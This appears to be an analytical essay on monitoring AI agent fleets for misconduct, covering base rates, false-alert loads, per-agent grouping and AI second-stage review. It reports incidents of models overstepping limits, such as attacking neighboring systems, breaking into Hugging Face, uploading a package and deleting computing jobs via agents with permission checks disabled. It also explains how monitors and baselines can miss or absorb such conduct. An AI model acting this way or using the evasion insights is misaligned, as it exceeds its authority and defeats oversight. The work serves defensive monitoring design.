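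OpenAI is more optimistic about its own monitors of this kind, which were not running on those tests. It estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident and improved its monitoring of such behavior. OpenAI also found in its investigation that unauthorized messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. An updating baseline could have absorbed that rise, just as it absorbs slow drift.

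### Replaying the decisive moments

Anthropic took the transcripts up to the point where each model committed itself to a harmful course and had other models choose the next step. This comes close to testing what others would have done in the same situation, which an employer cannot do with the colleagues of a human spy such as Robert Hanssen, who was spying in 1985.

In replays of Mythos 5's decision to publish the package, Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. Either newer model would have been a good reference for that decision. But in replays of the point where the research model attacked neighboring systems, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time, as the research model had. A company that used Opus 5 as its only reference would have concluded that the research model's choice was normal.

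Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with fresh copies of itself. It showed the copies the results of each action separately, without the run's history, and asked whether the system was real or simulated. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the system was real for about 1% of its actions. A copy with the same training can therefore be a useful reference if the fault arises from the run's history.

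These replays also make one part of the July disclosure less reassuring. The disclosure had highlighted that the research model stopped by itself once it recognized a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Recklessness without concealment

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four incidents. The incidents are good evidence that a model can do serious harm while pursuing the task it was given, but they don't test whether a baseline can catch an agent pursuing a secret goal or avoiding a monitor.

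The evidence about what the models "knew" is less clear. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when investigators described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity also gave weak signs that it had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic treats neither result as decisive. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route.

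For a baseline's purposes, the faults were nevertheless present from the start, because they came with the model and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe they were. They led to harm only when an exercise had no available solution and a route to the internet was open. This combination was rare, so a long record of ordinary work would have contained almost no misconduct. When Anthropic deliberately recreated it in the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of runs. An agent may therefore have a clean record only because it has rarely faced such conditions.

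The incidents were also easier to investigate because the models did not conceal what they were doing. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, and the research model wrote that it had recognized a real company. An agent trying to hide its conduct would have left those sentences out, and Anthropic's monitor would have flagged nothing in the research model's run without the sentence about the company.

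## How many alerts a fleet of agents would produce

When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, its first scan flagged 9.2 million, and seven of those were the runs it was looking for. A scan that flagged a hundred times fewer harmless transcripts would still have left about 92,000 to review, because serious misconduct was very rare in those records.

A company that monitors its agents every day has the same problem. Suppose it runs 10,000 agents, each agent completes 100 sessions (runs on a single task) a day, and 10 of these million sessions are harmful. If the company's detector flags 80% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, it raises 8 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of 0.08%. These numbers are assumptions, although Google's engineers describe a false positive rate of around 1% as common among published insider detectors.

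### Bayes' rule and the base-rate fallacy

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. In the example, b is 0.00001, d is 0.8 and f is 0.01, so:

precision = 0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.0008

An alert multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by d / f, which is 80 here. The odds are 1 to 99,999 before the alert and about 1 to 1,250 after it.

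People often overlook the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it, because false positives outnumber true positives by about a hundred to one.

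Axelsson applied the same reasoning to a small computer network with a couple of dozen users, a million log entries a day and two intrusions. Each intrusion affects about 10 entries, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000, twice that of the fleet. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would fall only to 58%. False alarms therefore matter much more than missed intrusions. In the fleet, raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 0.08% to 0.1%, whereas lowering the false positive rate has a large effect:

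| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08% | 208 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 7% | 2 to 3 |
| 0.0008% | 8 | 50% | 1, for under three hours |

The last column is calculated for reviewers who spend ten minutes on each alert and work eight hours a day. The detection rate is held at 80% throughout the table, which is generous because a detector usually misses more harmful sessions when its threshold is stricter.

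The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates at least ten times higher than the network required. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) concluded in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the fallacy persisted and that it was unclear how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

### What reviewers do with mostly false alerts

At a false positive rate of 1%, each of the 208 reviewers examines 48 alerts a day and sees a true one about every 26 working days. The 80% detection rate helps only if the reviewer recognizes that alert after more than a thousand false ones. If reviewers dismiss half of the true alerts, the company catches only 40% of harmful sessions.

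Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations, paper mills and ships lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. By that standard, even the last row of the table would be barely acceptable. Staff can also dismiss correct alerts, as the overloaded control staff at Société Générale did with alerts about Kerviel's trades.

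### Alerts about constant misconduct

So far, the example has assumed that the detector can distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones. Now suppose that each of ten agents has run one harmful session a day since it was deployed. If the baseline has fully absorbed these sessions, the detector flags them at the same 1% rate as harmless ones. The ratio d / f is then 1, so an alert does not change the odds that a session is harmful, which stay at 1 to 99,999.

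The company still gets about 10,000 alerts a day, but on average only one every ten days is true. Its 208 reviewers would find as many harmful sessions by picking 10,000 sessions a day at random. A stricter threshold no longer improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the company would get 100 alerts a day, and about one every 1,000 days would be true.

Suppose that five of the ten agents turned harmful after a period of honest work, while the other five were misaligned from the start. Each day, the detector would catch an average of 4 of the 5 harmful sessions by agents that had changed, and 0.05 of the 5 by those misaligned from the start. About 99% of confirmed cases would therefore involve a change in behavior. The company might conclude that its agents are rarely misaligned from the start, even though half of the harmful ones are.

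### How common harmful sessions might be

Nobody knows the true base rate for AI agents, and the closest published figures differ enormously. The lowest is seven runs among Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, or 1 in 69 million. The highest comes from the AISI test in which agents were deliberately given internet access. According to a blog post summarizing a company document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), 10 of the 122 runs in that test took unsanctioned action against real targets. The table applies the fleet's detector to both figures and to two assumed rates in between.

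| Base rate | Source | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 69 million | Anthropic's search | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Assumption in the fleet example | 0.08% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Assumption | 7% | 89% |
| 1 in 12 | AISI's test | 88% | 99.9% |

Neither published figure describes ordinary office work. Anthropic's search covered tests and training as well as other work, and it counted only serious incidents that involved internet access. AISI's figure comes from one hacking exercise run without the normal safeguards. The bottom row still shows why a detector can look excellent in a laboratory test, where harmful runs are common, and then fail in a company.

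Surveys of companies can also mislead about the base rate. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix. At 95% of their companies, an AI agent or other autonomous system had been linked to an insider incident in the past year. This figure counts companies with at least one incident of any severity, so it would include a company with one harmful session a year and a million sessions a day, a base rate of 1 in 365 million.

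### When one model runs every session

The calculations so far give each session its own small chance of being harmful. But if all 10,000 agents run on the same model, their behavior depends on whether that model is misaligned.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model would do harm in one session out of 1,000. The expected number of harmful sessions is again 10 a day (1% of 1,000), but there is a 99% chance that the fleet has none and every alert is false. There is a 1% chance that it has about 1,000 a day, in which case the detector raises 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, for a precision of 7.4%.

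Finding out whether the model is misaligned therefore takes less work than finding every harmful session. One person can review 50 randomly chosen alerts in about a day. If the model is misaligned, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them is a true alert. If the reviewer finds none, the probability that the model is misaligned in this way falls from 1% to about 0.02%.

If the baseline includes the misconduct, only one alert in 1,000 points to a harmful session, and reviewing 50 alerts would give only a 5% chance of finding one. For a 99% chance, reviewers would need to examine about 4,600 alerts or the same number of random sessions. Two people could do this in about ten weeks, which may be worthwhile before a company relies on a new model for sensitive work. If only one session in 100,000 were harmful, however, they would have to examine about 460,000. In every case, the reviewers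 must also be able to recognize the harm.

Anthropic also assesses misalignment at the level of the model, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by the blogger thezvi. The company distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe pervasive misalignment it does not know about, and is less confident about the context-dependent kind. thezvi largely accepts the first judgment but doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice a problem, because the company overlooked the break-ins in its own tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

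The 1% in the example remains an assumption because "very unlikely" does not specify a rate. Context-dependent misalignment would also make harmful sessions cluster. A fleet might have none for months and then hundreds in a day, when a new kind of task triggers the misalignment. A sample of 4,600 sessions from the quiet months would not reveal the problem.

### Alert volumes in practice

Ten thousand alerts a day is a realistic number for a large organization. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how security teams maintain their detection rules, cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a working security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these corresponded to true attacks, or between 2 and 13 a day, which is similar to the 8 true alerts in the fleet example. Reviewing every alert for ten minutes would have taken between 500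 and 2,800 reviewers.

Another 27% of the alerts came from attacks that had failed, and 49% from activity that matched a rule but had a legitimate business reason. Security teams often handle the last group by writing exclusions, which make a rule ignore a particular kind of activity. The paper finds that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Each one reduces false alerts but could also hide an agent whose misconduct resembles the excluded activity.

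Google's insider detector, Facade, works at a still larger scale, handling about 10 billion events a year, or 27 million a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 27,000 false alerts a day. The volume would be far higher if Google had not first condensed its logs a thousandfold. According to *Facade*, a year of raw logs contains about 10 trillion actions, which Google reduced partly by recording repeated visits to the same resource within two hours only once.

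AI companies have published less about monitoring their own agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a system in which AI models review samples of the company's internal traffic after the fact. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, and covers all extended-reasoning output from common agent software. Another also reads the model's instructions, and covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other traffic that involves tools. A further stage removes false positives, leaving about 50 records a week for people to examine. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31.

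A small team can manage 50 records a week, but calculating the precision requires knowing how many of them involve real misconduct. The count also leaves out anything the monitoring missed. In one incident the blog post describes, an employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. The monitoring covered none of these agents, and staff learned of them only because the jobs had disappeared.

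### Grouping alerts by agent

A company can reduce its workload by reviewing agents instead of individual sessions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly focuses on human users, defining the base rate as the proportion of hackers among them. It also proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal, because responding to every one is too expensive.

Counting agents instead of sessions can make the base rate look much better. Axelsson calls the choice of what to count the "unit of analysis problem". If the fleet's ten harmful sessions come from ten different agents, the base rate is 1 in 1,000 agents instead of 1 in 100,000 sessions. But an honest agent that runs 100 sessions in a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alert that day, so a rule that flags any agent with an alert would flag more than 6,000 agents a day. Grouping sessions by agent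 helps only if the company counts how many alerts each agent has, rather than flagging every agent that has one.

Counting alerts per agent works very well if all ten harmful sessions come from one agent. That agent would have about nine alerts a day, while honest agents average one. Among 10,000 honest agents, the highest daily count would typically be six or seven, and one would reach nine only about once every four months. The misaligned agent would therefore usually have the most alerts on the first day.

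If the harmful sessions come from ten agents, each of those agents averages 1.8 alerts a day. Thousands of honest agents will have two or more that day, so the company has to collect evidence for longer. After 30 days, an honest agent would have about 30 alerts and a misaligned one about 54. A limit of 48 alerts would flag eight or nine of the ten misaligned agents and about 14 honest ones, for a precision of nearly 40%. By then, the ten agents would have completed 300 harmful sessions.

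This calculation assumes that false alerts fall on honest agents at random, but some agents have unusual jobs and will look abnormal every month. Google saw a similar pattern with its employees, whose rankings changed little from day to day. In its test, auditors therefore skipped anyone they had audited in the past seven days, which helped them find more of the simulated attackers. However, an auditor who examines an insider just before an attack will not look at that person again for a week.

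Grouping cannot help detect misconduct that is already part of the baseline. An agent that has conducted one harmful session a day since deployment would still average one alert a day after a year, the same as an honest agent.

### Ranking within an alert budget

A company can rank sessions by how unusual they are and review as many as it can afford, instead of setting a threshold. This keeps the cost fixed, but nobody reviews the sessions below the cutoff.

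With one reviewer, the fleet's alert budget is 48 sessions a day, or 0.0048% of the total. A harmful session gets reviewed only if it looks more unusual than almost every harmless one. Facade ranks people by how unusual their activity is, and with a budget of ten audits a day it found 3 to 4 of 15 simulated attackers. A fixed budget keeps the false positive rate low even if the system catches nothing. If all 48 sessions reviewed each day were harmless, the false positive rate would be 0.0048% and the detection rate would be zero.

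If the baseline already includes the misconduct, the ranking is no better than a random order, and a single reviewer would find a harmful session about once every six years.

### AI review as a second stage

AI models can examine far more alerts than people can. Suppose a language model reads each of the fleet's 10,008 daily alerts and passes on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. Human reviewers then receive 7.2 true alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of about 7%. Two or three people can review these, instead of the 208 needed without the model, and the company still catches 72% of harmful sessions.

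The number of false alerts that reach people depends heavily on which model reviews them. In Flynt's tests, models with equally accurate final verdicts differed greatly in how many false alarms they raised at the first step. A model that forwarded half of the fleet's false alerts, instead of 1%, would leave people with 5,000 to check.

The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent errors. This is unlikely, because the language model may flag a harmless session for the same reason the detector did. Suppose, as in the operations center that Yang and colleagues measured, that about half of the alerts concern unusual activity with a legitimate business reason. A language model given only the transcript may not have that information. If it passes on 20% of those alerts and 1% of the other false ones, people receive about 1,050 false alerts instead of 100. Precision falls to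 0.7%, and the company needs 22 reviewers. Giving the language model access to work orders and approvals would help, provided the agent cannot write them itself.

AI reviewers can also miss the same harmful sessions. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to conclude that the model was attacking a simulation. An agent that misleads one reviewer may also mislead another built on a similar model, so adding AI reviewers may help less than calculated.

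A later stage also cannot recover what an earlier one failed to pass on. For its first review, in July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet. The agent found about 141,000 but missed a set from other tests with internet access, which included the January break-in. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation organization METR.

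This is a serious limitation if the first stage is a baseline that treats the misconduct as normal. Of the ten harmful sessions a day, the baseline would pass on 0.1 to the language model, which would flag 0.09. The company would do better to have the language model read all million sessions. With the same error rates, it would flag 9 harmful sessions and 10,000 harmless ones. That is as many false alerts as before, but the detection rate no longer depends on whether the agents were ever honest. A further AI review with independent errors would reduce the flagged sessions to about 8 harmful and 100 harmless.

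The first reading of every session would cost $10,000 a day, assuming one cent per session. Sampling 0.2% of sessions, the lowest of the Anthropic rates mentioned above, would cost $20 a day, but the sample of 2,000 sessions would include a harmful one about once every 50 days.
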